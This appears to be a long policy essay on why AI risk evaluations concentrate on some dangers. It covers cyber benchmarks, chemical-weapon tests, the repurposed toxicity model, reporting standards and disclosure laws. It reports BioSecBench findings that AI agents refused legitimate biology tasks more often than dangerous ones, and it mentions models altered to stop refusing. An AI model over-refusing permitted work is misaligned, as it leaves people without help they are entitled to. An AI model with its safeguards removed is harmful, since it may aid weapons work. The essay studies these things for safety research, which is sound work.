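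A model that discovers an unknown flaw makes a better conference talk, and gets more attention in evaluation, than one that tries thousands of old flaws on companies that never updated their software, but the second is closer to what the NCSC is seeing. Tests of the strongest models are still useful as a warning, because criminals might get abilities like those seen on Zero Energy fairly soon. In 2025 open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed, although AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent advances as quickly. For measuring how much harm AI is doing now, though, insurance claims and police reports would be more useful than another cyber range.

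### Disclosure customs or easy scoring

AI hacking may get so much testing because security researchers are used to publishing weaknesses, or, more simply, because hacking is easy to score. The gaps in testing give some support to the simpler explanation. Fraud is part of the same field and benefits from the same customs, but testers have measured it less, and measuring it requires human participants. Network defenders are also hard to include in an automatic test.

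Defensive tests are almost as easy to score as offensive ones, so ease of scoring can't explain why they are scarce. To test a repair, a computer can rerun the attack and check that the program still works. Part of the reason may be that people in security become famous more often for breaking things than for fixing them. But companies also use their safety frameworks mainly to judge whether a model is dangerous, so testers would concentrate on attacks even if nobody cared about fame.

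A field's customs affect what becomes public more than ease of scoring does. Virology quizzes are also easy to score, and companies run many of them, but SecureBio keeps its questions private. In cybersecurity, Cybench's puzzles are public, and Anthropic could publish code that demonstrated the attack on HAWK. The difference in danger matters too, since a software maker can patch a flaw in weeks and there is no equivalent fix for the human body.

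Disclosure also helped make hacking easy to score. Benchmark builders can take thousands of real flaws from public records, often with both the faulty and repaired versions of the program. These records exist because earlier researchers insisted on publishing, and without them each team would have had to find its own flaws.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing kinds of software that are equally easy to test but have different customs about publishing flaws. People who find flaws in web browsers usually publish them, while makers of military and some industrial systems share far less. If AI benchmarks largely ignored those systems even where a team could legally obtain and run the software, ease of scoring alone would not explain the pattern.

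## Chemical safety: familiar substances and a risk grouped with biology

Researchers have long studied the dangers of some chemicals far more than others. This pattern is a useful comparison for AI because regulators have published lists of the chemicals they want studied, so we can check whether researchers responded.

### The same metals, year after year

Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, examined 119,636 articles published in 78 environmental journals from 2000 to 2009. An index of the substances each article dealt with gave 760,056 links between articles and substances. Twenty substances accounted for 12% of the links, and the top ten were all metals or close relatives such as arsenic. Copper came first with 9,573 articles. Lead had 8,926, although people have known since antiquity that it is poisonous.

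For comparison, the team looked up 13 widely produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had named as high priorities in 2006 because so little was known about them. Together they had 352 links in the decade, about one for every 27 articles on copper. One chemical had 242 of those links, and the other 12 shared 110. Four never appeared, according to the paper's table (five according to its text). The EPA's list made little difference, as the group averaged 36 links a year before it and 39 a year in the three years after.

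Grandjean and colleagues attribute the focus on familiar substances to habit, convenience and credit. A laboratory can test hundreds of samples for metals in a week with a common, inexpensive instrument, perhaps enough for a paper. Supervisors who have studied metals steer their students towards them. Funders can easily find experts to review a proposal on a familiar substance, and the results are easier to predict. The detection method may fail for an unfamiliar substance, which corresponds to a lower chance of success in Kleinberg and Oren's model of credit.

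The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that famous chemicals attract research because they are famous, but the evidence for it is weaker. The most prestigious third of the journals supplied 58% of the links to the top 20 substances and 56% of all links, so these journals hardly favoured familiar chemicals. The team reported citations only for the popular substances, so we can't tell whether a researcher who chose a neglected one would have been cited less. Some repetition is also justified, because people are still exposed to lead.

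Later counts also find that research concentrates on a few chemicals, but they show more change in which chemicals are studied. Kristiansson, Coria and colleagues (2021), in *Does the scientific knowledge reflect the chemical diversity of environmental pollution?*, searched 131,227 papers from 2000 to 2019 for 18,928 chemicals. Sixty-five chemicals accounted for half of all mentions, and 81% never appeared. But the number of different chemicals mentioned each year more than tripled, from 515 to 1,716, mainly because the field grew. Heavy metals' share of mentions fell by about a quarter. The painkiller diclofenac, which had no mentions in 2000, became one of the most studied chemicals after scientists found that it was wiping out vultures in Pakistan.

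Regulation seems to lead researchers away from some substances and keep them measuring others. The pesticide lindane appeared in 1.5% of papers in 2000 but only 0.05% in 2019, ten years after an international ban. Kristiansson and colleagues estimate that such shifts take at least a decade. But Muir, Getzinger and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, say laboratories keep measuring the same substances because of regulatory needs and because new ones, which may lack established methods and reference samples, are difficult to measure. In their data for 1978 to 2018, 100 of 19,776 substances account for 34% of the reports. A rule that makes laboratories monitor lead will produce more data on lead every year, but a list of priorities may produce very little if it comes without money or a method.

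Government agencies that test river water don't need citations, so their monitoring gives a rough idea of how much academic credit affects which chemicals get measured. According to Chemistry World, one database of American surface water holds 64 million records from 310,000 sites, but they cover only about 1,900 chemicals. Muir and colleagues put the number registered for large-scale use worldwide at about 350,000. Cost, methods and rules would probably keep measurement narrow even if researchers stopped caring about credit.

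Commercial interest can also lead companies to study chemicals that might otherwise be neglected. Kristiansson and colleagues found that company authors held leading positions on at least half the papers about three chemicals used in cosmetics, all of which European regulators were considering restricting. The companies studied these chemicals heavily, but they also had a stake in the results.

### A drug-discovery program in reverse

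The best-known study of chemical risk from AI began when Spiez Laboratory invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. Spiez is a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the invitation to 2020, but the company's own slides (2024) date it to 2021. The slides also show an email of 27 August 2021, about two weeks before the conference, in which the chief executive, Sean Ekins, asked a colleague, Fabio Urbina, for ideas.

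The company's software proposes new molecules and normally marks down any that it predicts will be toxic. Urbina and Ekins made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Urbina and Ekins did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make the new ones.

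They wrote up the exercise with two specialists in weapons and dual-use research, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins recalls that they first submitted the paper to *Science*, which rejected it. They had used public data and software and had already left out some details, but *Nature Machine Intelligence* and its reviewers asked for more cuts. The reviewers could see parts of the method that readers could not. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins adds that Spiez had approved the paper before submission and that publication took five months. The journal released the paper by mistake in March 2022, before telling the authors.

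The paper got far more attention than most work on AI risk. Ekins lists a discussion with White House officials, a phone call from the FBI, an invitation to a workshop involving the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and coverage by more than a dozen news outlets. He thinks the war in Ukraine, which had just begun, increased the interest. Strangers also emailed to ask for the molecules, which the company refused to share. An alarming result can therefore bring researchers a lot of recognition even when they withhold the method, but the publicity can also attract people who want the dangerous information.

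The researchers recommended controlled access to such software, a hotline for reporting misuse and more ethics training, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Critics doubted that the experiment justified new rules. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that specialists already knew such models could be used to seek toxic molecules as well as avoid them. He added that the software could not assess whether a molecule was practical to produce or had the physical properties a weapon needs, and that attackers had little use for new agents when old ones were deadly enough. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that slowed medical research without stopping a determined state. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that ideas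 which looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice.

Ekins replies that the software's rediscovery of known weapons was enough validation. The rediscovery is good evidence that the software can find highly toxic molecules, but it doesn't show that anyone could make or use the new ones.

The authors admitted that they had been naive about misuse and said people in their field are not trained to think about it. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, thinks better training would not be enough, because culture, economics and politics also determine which questions scientists ask. The company's history supports this, since it had built toxicity models for years and looked at the risk of misuse only when a government institute asked it to give a talk.

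### What the Chemical Weapons Convention allows

Someone would have to make the new molecules to find out whether they were as dangerous as the software predicted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends a permitted use, such as medicine, farming, research or protection against chemical weapons, and has a type and quantity that fit that use.

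The strictest rules cover a short list of chemicals with few peaceful uses, including the main nerve agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without its government declaring it to inspectors, but only declared facilities may make them for protective purposes.

A defence laboratory might therefore be able to check parts of a model's advice on nerve agents as protective work, but would probably not publish the results. The convention hardly affects quizzes or tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because neither produces a chemical.

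It also does not prevent proxy tasks, such as having beginners make an ordinary medicine or dye with and without a chatbot. If such trials are rare, cost, laboratory safety and a lack of interest are more likely reasons.

### Chemical tests in model reports

Evaluators have mostly tested what chatbots know about chemistry. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the set of public quizzes many companies use, has 408 questions on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) puts the cost of the whole set, which also covers cybersecurity, at more than $200,000. The quiz makers wrote questions about topics close to dangerous knowledge and removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

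The chemistry scores are less precise than the biology scores because the chemistry quiz has fewer questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the 95% intervals extend more than 4 points either side of a chemistry score and about 2 points either side of a biology score. Two models' scores therefore have to differ by roughly 6 points in chemistry, but only 3 in biology, to reliably tell the models apart.

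The larger problem is that the chemistry quiz has become too easy for its results to reassure anyone. Human experts scored 43.3% on it, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and the four models in the Code World Model report scored between 65% and 77%. The virology quiz also became too easy in early 2025, but researchers followed it up with a laboratory trial.

Evaluators have automatic tests of chemistry, but the number of questions is a poor guide to how much attention a subject gets. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 test items, and finds that chemistry benchmarks give safety more weight than those in mathematics or physics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used five chemical benchmarks, three for knowledge and two for refusals, and found that most models answered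 requests they should have refused.

Four model reports from 2026 better show the balance between the two subjects. They are the *Beam Model Technical Report*, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and *Apertus 1.5*, which describes a medium-sized open-weight model.

| Report | Biology | Chemistry |
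|---|---|---|
| Beam | Tests of knowledge, agents' work, refusals and help to human participants | The 408-question quiz |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | The 1,273-question quiz and the Virology Capabilities Test | The 408-question quiz and expert-written questions about images of molecules |
| Anthropic | Tests run by people, and automated tests for two danger thresholds | Tests run by people, under a joint heading with biology |
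| Apertus 1.5 | Left out of the weapons test | Requests for weapon recipes, including to versions altered to stop refusing |

Beam has the widest gap between its biology and chemistry testing. Its developer acknowledges that a high score on the chemistry quiz does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. For biology, it also tested whether the model helped people. Amazon treated the two subjects more evenly, and Apertus's developers reversed the usual priority by putting chemistry first.

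Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but its card lists all the automated tests for them under biological risk. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement from outside, says the newest automated test it knows of for the higher threshold, added in May 2026, was about designing RNA. The card includes a test of organic chemistry, but in the chapter on what the model can do for users. Anthropic therefore presented a chemical skill as a benefit, although some of the same skill could help an attacker.

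OpenAI also groups chemistry with biology. Its *ChatGPT agent* card treats the product as highly capable in the "Biological and Chemical" domain, but summarizes the threshold as helping a novice cause "severe biological harm". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), an outside review that compares three companies' reports with the STREAM reporting standard, also treats "ChemBio" as one field.

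These few reports can't show what the whole industry does, and a joint heading for chemical and biological risks may obscure whether chemical tests were run. The uplift study with 527 teams, for example, included chemical topics.

### Whether chemistry needs more tests of its own

People who want chemistry tested separately from biology accept that the two share methods and depend on practical skill. A model that can interpret an unclear laboratory result may be useful in either. But chemists also plan syntheses, work out why a reaction failed and adapt small processes to a larger scale. Scores on virus questions, or on a quiz about a fixed list of dangerous substances, may not predict how well a model helps with any of these tasks. If biologists design most of the joint tests, they may not notice what is missing. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in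 chemistry, shows how easily this happens, since it discusses misuse largely by extending the results of biological studies to chemistry by analogy.

The usual reply is that the worst biological attacks would be worse than the worst chemical ones. A chemical weapon can harm only the people exposed to the amount released, while a virus can spread around the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted chemical attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people, while an engineered pandemic has a 0.01% chance and would kill 10 million. The expected deaths are then 10 a year from the chemical attack and 1,000 a year from the pandemic, even though the pandemic is a hundred times less likely.

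Evaluators might answer that they would learn more from another chemical test because they have already run many biological ones, but with these numbers they would have to learn far more from it to save as many lives. A chemical test that helped prevent a tenth of the chemical risk would save one expected life a year, as would a biological test that helped prevent a thousandth of the biological risk. If the pandemic killed only 100,000 people, though, the two risks would be equal and the chemical test would be a much better choice. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how likely and how deadly an engineered pandemic would be, which nobody knows well.

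The choice of tests also depends on the attacker developers have in mind. The developers of Apertus assumed a moderately skilled person working at home, so they left out biological weapons, which need specialised equipment. They thought biological tests mattered more for the most advanced models. The altered versions gave realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information for someone to make a weapon at home, or anything that was not already on the web. Groups outside government have carried out chemical attacks. In 1995 a Japanese cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

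Severity explains well why companies test biology more, but not why they so often test chemistry with a quiz that is now too easy to detect differences between models. If a risk is worth measuring, the test should be able to detect those differences. Convenience is a better explanation, because the quiz, like the instrument that measures metals, is cheap and familiar.

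## Ways to change the incentives

People are unlikely to build a better chemistry test unless they gain from it. Hiring committees could give more credit for difficult measurements, and funders could pay for them through grant calls. Other remedies change the rules for reporting and publishing results, or pay people to measure risks whether or not they publish.

### Reporting standards

A company loses little by describing its biological tests vaguely if readers have no agreed list of what a report should include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, provide such a list for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and non-profits, and chose 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each.

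| Part of the report | Criteria | Examples of what readers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The kind of attacker, and which scores would rule a danger in or out |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answers and how far the graders agreed |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 3 | The version tested, its safeguards, and the prompts and tools used |
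| Results | 3 | Scores with margins of error |
| Comparison | 5 | How well human experts did, who they were and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Under STREAM, a company may black out parts of a sample question if readers can still see how complex the task is. It may also leave out other dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers sort information by who may see it, and STREAM adds a way to tell the public that an independent body has checked the withheld details.

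The audit *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria the audit counted were partly met by at least one report, but no report did well throughout. The best-described test of o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

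Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology quiz in a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in its harder format, in which a model must find all the correct answers. This showed an improvement that the easier format had hidden, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 scoring 35%.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether companies comply with the standard. The three people who conducted the audit also helped write STREAM, although they invited the companies to dispute their marks. Repeating the audit with reports from 2026 would show whether STREAM has made a difference.

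STREAM gives marks for describing a test fully, even if the test is poor. A company could get full marks for reporting the 408-question chemistry quiz, though it would have to explain how little a score on that quiz can show. The first version leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, so a company gains no marks by running a laboratory trial. STREAM also can't be applied to a risk that a company never tests for.

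Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. The typical paper used models 10.45 points behind the best available on a standard index of ability, more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the lag was only 3.52 points. This may be because authors who record dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers exaggerate their lag.

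Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want editors to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. They also want funders to provide access to models. This would tie the standard to things academics already need. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) makes a similar proposal for conference papers, including those that claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. But a company doesn't need a NeurIPS paper and could make the same claim in a system card, while a university team would have to meet the stricter standard or lose the credit for publishing.

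### Restricted tests

A team can also publish its findings but withhold the test. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond to 107 biology tasks. They adapted 61 tasks from published research and invented the other 46, which are requests with a hidden danger. In one, the agent is asked to help produce a protein and learns that it is a toxin on opening the attached file.

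Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Most combinations refused legitimate tasks more often than dangerous ones. The companies' filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen" and miss dangers buried in the data. The paper reports these useful findings without giving attackers the 46 requests. The public can download two example tasks, and access to the rest is restricted.

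The authors still get a named benchmark and a paper that others can cite. Most of the lead authors work at two biotechnology companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, which may also gain customers or influence with model developers. A doctoral student would gain less. Other teams can't run the full test without permission, so it is unlikely to spread from paper to paper as public benchmarks do. NeurIPS also normally requires the main part of a new benchmark to be public.

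Keeping most of the tasks private makes the work harder to check. Readers can study the two examples and the scoring method, but they can't judge whether the other 60 legitimate tasks are harmless or whether an expert could find the danger in the other 45. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks, which were reviewed only internally, and the paper's data statement gives no procedure for requesting access. The tasks could contain mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models' scores on several public biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, partly because of errors in the questions. Only the owners of a private test, and people they give access to, can look for such errors in it.

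SecureBio's rules address part of this problem. It gives companies only overall scores, forbids them to train on its questions, publishes its own report beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects its mistakes publicly. In April 2026 SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, with the biological filters off, and reported that the model beat every expert score on its fixed-question tests. This gave readers an assessment that OpenAI hadn't written, but they still had to trust SecureBio's questions.

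A journal could have reviewers inspect the whole test in confidence. *Nature Machine Intelligence* did something like this for the paper on toxic molecules, whose reviewers saw parts of the method that readers could not. This would give authors proper credit for a secret test, as long as the journal could find qualified reviewers with no stake in the result.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Finding no effect therefore doesn't hurt the researchers' chances of publication.

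*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the format reduced the suppression of null results, the number of false positives, or both. The comparison can't show how much of the gap the format caused, because researchers chose which format to use. They may have picked registered reports for ideas they already doubted, such as surprising claims they wanted to recheck.

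The format could also make slow studies less risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student's study of teenagers and chatbots takes 12 months, including 2 months of planning, and that journals accept half of all submissions. Under ordinary review, she would work 24 months on average for each accepted paper. If journals judged plans instead and accepted half of those, she would average 14 months, with 4 spent on two plans and 10 on carrying out the accepted one.

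She would also have to wait for the reviewers before she could begin, and by then the models and the test in her plan might be out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses the turnover of language models to limit p-hacking, in which researchers adjust a study until it gives the result they want. P-hacking is easy with a language model because a researcher can reword the instructions and run the study again within minutes. Under the paper's method, researchers publicly commit to their instructions, their analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the study on the first qualifying model released. They can't have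 adjusted the study to suit that model because it didn't exist when they made the commitment.

They tested the method on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. They assumed the answer was none because chatbots were not yet widely available. They set up each model in 11 ways. When a setup gave a false result with one model, it did not do so with the next model in about 73% of cases.

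They then tried the method themselves, registering the plan in March 2026 and waiting for a new model. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify, and 6 of the 7 setups that had misled the previous model did not mislead it. Seven setups is a small sample, and more than a quarter of the false results persisted in the larger test. But the method would suit a journal that accepted plans in advance, because a six-month review would no longer make the plan obsolete. It suits automated tests better than laboratory trials, which can't begin on the day a model appears.

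*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents older objections to registering plans in this field, through a dialogue between an invented supporter and an invented sceptic. The sceptic points out that most researchers work with existing data and can look at it before they register a plan. Registering a plan to test a model that hasn't been released yet largely answers this. The sceptic also worries that registration favours studies that test a definite hypothesis over open exploration. This objection is more serious for AI risks, because a researcher who talks to a chatbot for weeks to find out what might go wrong can't write down the hypothesis first. If journals gave registered studies extra prestige, fewer people might look for harms that nobody has listed.

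Two conferences held workshops on registered plans in 2019 and 2021, but Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign by 2023 that the workshops had changed what researchers did. A lighter option is to ask about registration in a reporting standard. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a test's builders publicly registered its design before building it. This discourages people from changing a test's purpose afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a publication.

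Dangerous subjects need an extra step, because no responsible journal can promise to print everything a virology trial finds. The journal and the researchers could agree in advance which details to leave out whatever the result, so that readers couldn't tell from the amount withheld whether the finding was alarming.

### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers can make companies report results they would rather keep private. The two most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which was enacted in 2025.

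The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

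| | European code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation; also other large-scale risks they identify | Catastrophic risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Who gets the fullest account | The EU's AI Office, which receives the company's safety framework without redactions | The public, in reports that companies may redact |
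| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must say whether it used any |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks. The law firm ZwillGen explains that California requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and that they can do this in a system card. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a company must publish its report before deploying the model. Google's three-week delay in publishing the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law today.

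SB 53 does little to widen the range of risks that get measured, because the leading companies already tested for the ones it covers. It should mainly affect companies that ran tests but reported the results late or not at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that, without outside verification, the state may only be able to act in fairly blatant cases. A company that ran a weak test and summarised it honestly would probably have complied.

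The European code is broader, and its most interesting addition is manipulation, because Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on persuasion. If companies tested for manipulation much more after signing, while academic rewards stayed the same, that would be good evidence that a legal duty can change what gets measured. But the fullest results go to the AI Office, and the code protects confidential information, so someone who counted public reports might miss the change.

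Neither set of rules is likely to reverse the decline in public reporting on bias and energy use. The European documentation form has a field for energy use, but companies give the form to the AI Office only on request. Reuel and colleagues argue for laws that require developers to disclose such information, because only developers can report reliably on costs, infrastructure and the treatment of data workers. Their interviews suggest that a legal requirement would work, since a company employee named regulation as one of the few reasons evaluations get done. But a short list of required tests could do harm if a busy safety team dropped other tests to complete it.

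### Access and protection for outsiders

Outsiders can test for risks that a company would rather ignore, but they need access to its models and some assurance that it won't punish them. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may break the company's terms of use and lose her account.

Signatories to the European code must have independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A company is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should be able to examine the model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards. The code also bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally lets a company delay publication for at most 30 business days, a limit similar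 to the disclosure deadlines in cybersecurity.

These provisions help people whom a company has accepted as evaluators. They do less for a student with an ordinary account and an unusual question. California's law requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Employees may know about tests that their company never published, but the law doesn't give outsiders any access.

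### Commissioned public testing

A public institute can pay people to measure a risk even if no journal would publish the result. Its staff can run the same test on every new model for years, which would earn an academic little credit after the first paper. The AI Security Institute used repeated tests to show that models completed over 40% of its hour-long software tasks by 2025, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

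The publicly funded structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study offer some evidence that freeing testers from the need for academic credit improves the quality of their work. But those biologists' funders had also asked for a wide variety of proteins. Government laboratories that monitor rivers don't depend on academic credit either, and they still test for few chemicals. So removing that dependence isn't enough to widen what testers measure; someone also has to ask for a wider range.

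The people who ask for government tests of AI are mostly ministers and security officials. The main trends in model capabilities that the AI Security Institute has published cover chemistry and biology, cyberattacks and autonomy, which are similar to the risks in companies' safety frameworks. A minister who worried more about discrimination could commission tests for it. The next minister could cancel those tests, but would find it much harder to redirect a university researcher with a permanent post.

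Public testers also depend on companies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, which makes their tests less rigorous. METR, which works with the AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, gets access to models and free use of them from the companies it assesses. Testers may hesitate to choose a test that could embarrass a company if that company can withdraw their access. The AI Office can now demand access, so it should be less subject to this pressure.

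Governments may then keep the results secret, as the American government has done with much of its testing. Several public institutes have tried to set common expectations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series with posts from the EU, France and Singapore. It advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document their methods, but this is only guidance and ministers can ignore it.

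A right to publish is harder to ignore when it is written into a contract. When the AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run its trial of cyberattack skills, RAND published the study under its own name. Governments could include a right to publish in every such contract, with a fixed period for removing dangerous details, and set aside part of the budget for risks that no ministry has asked about. Testers would then earn some credit for their work, and governments would find it harder to withhold results they disliked.
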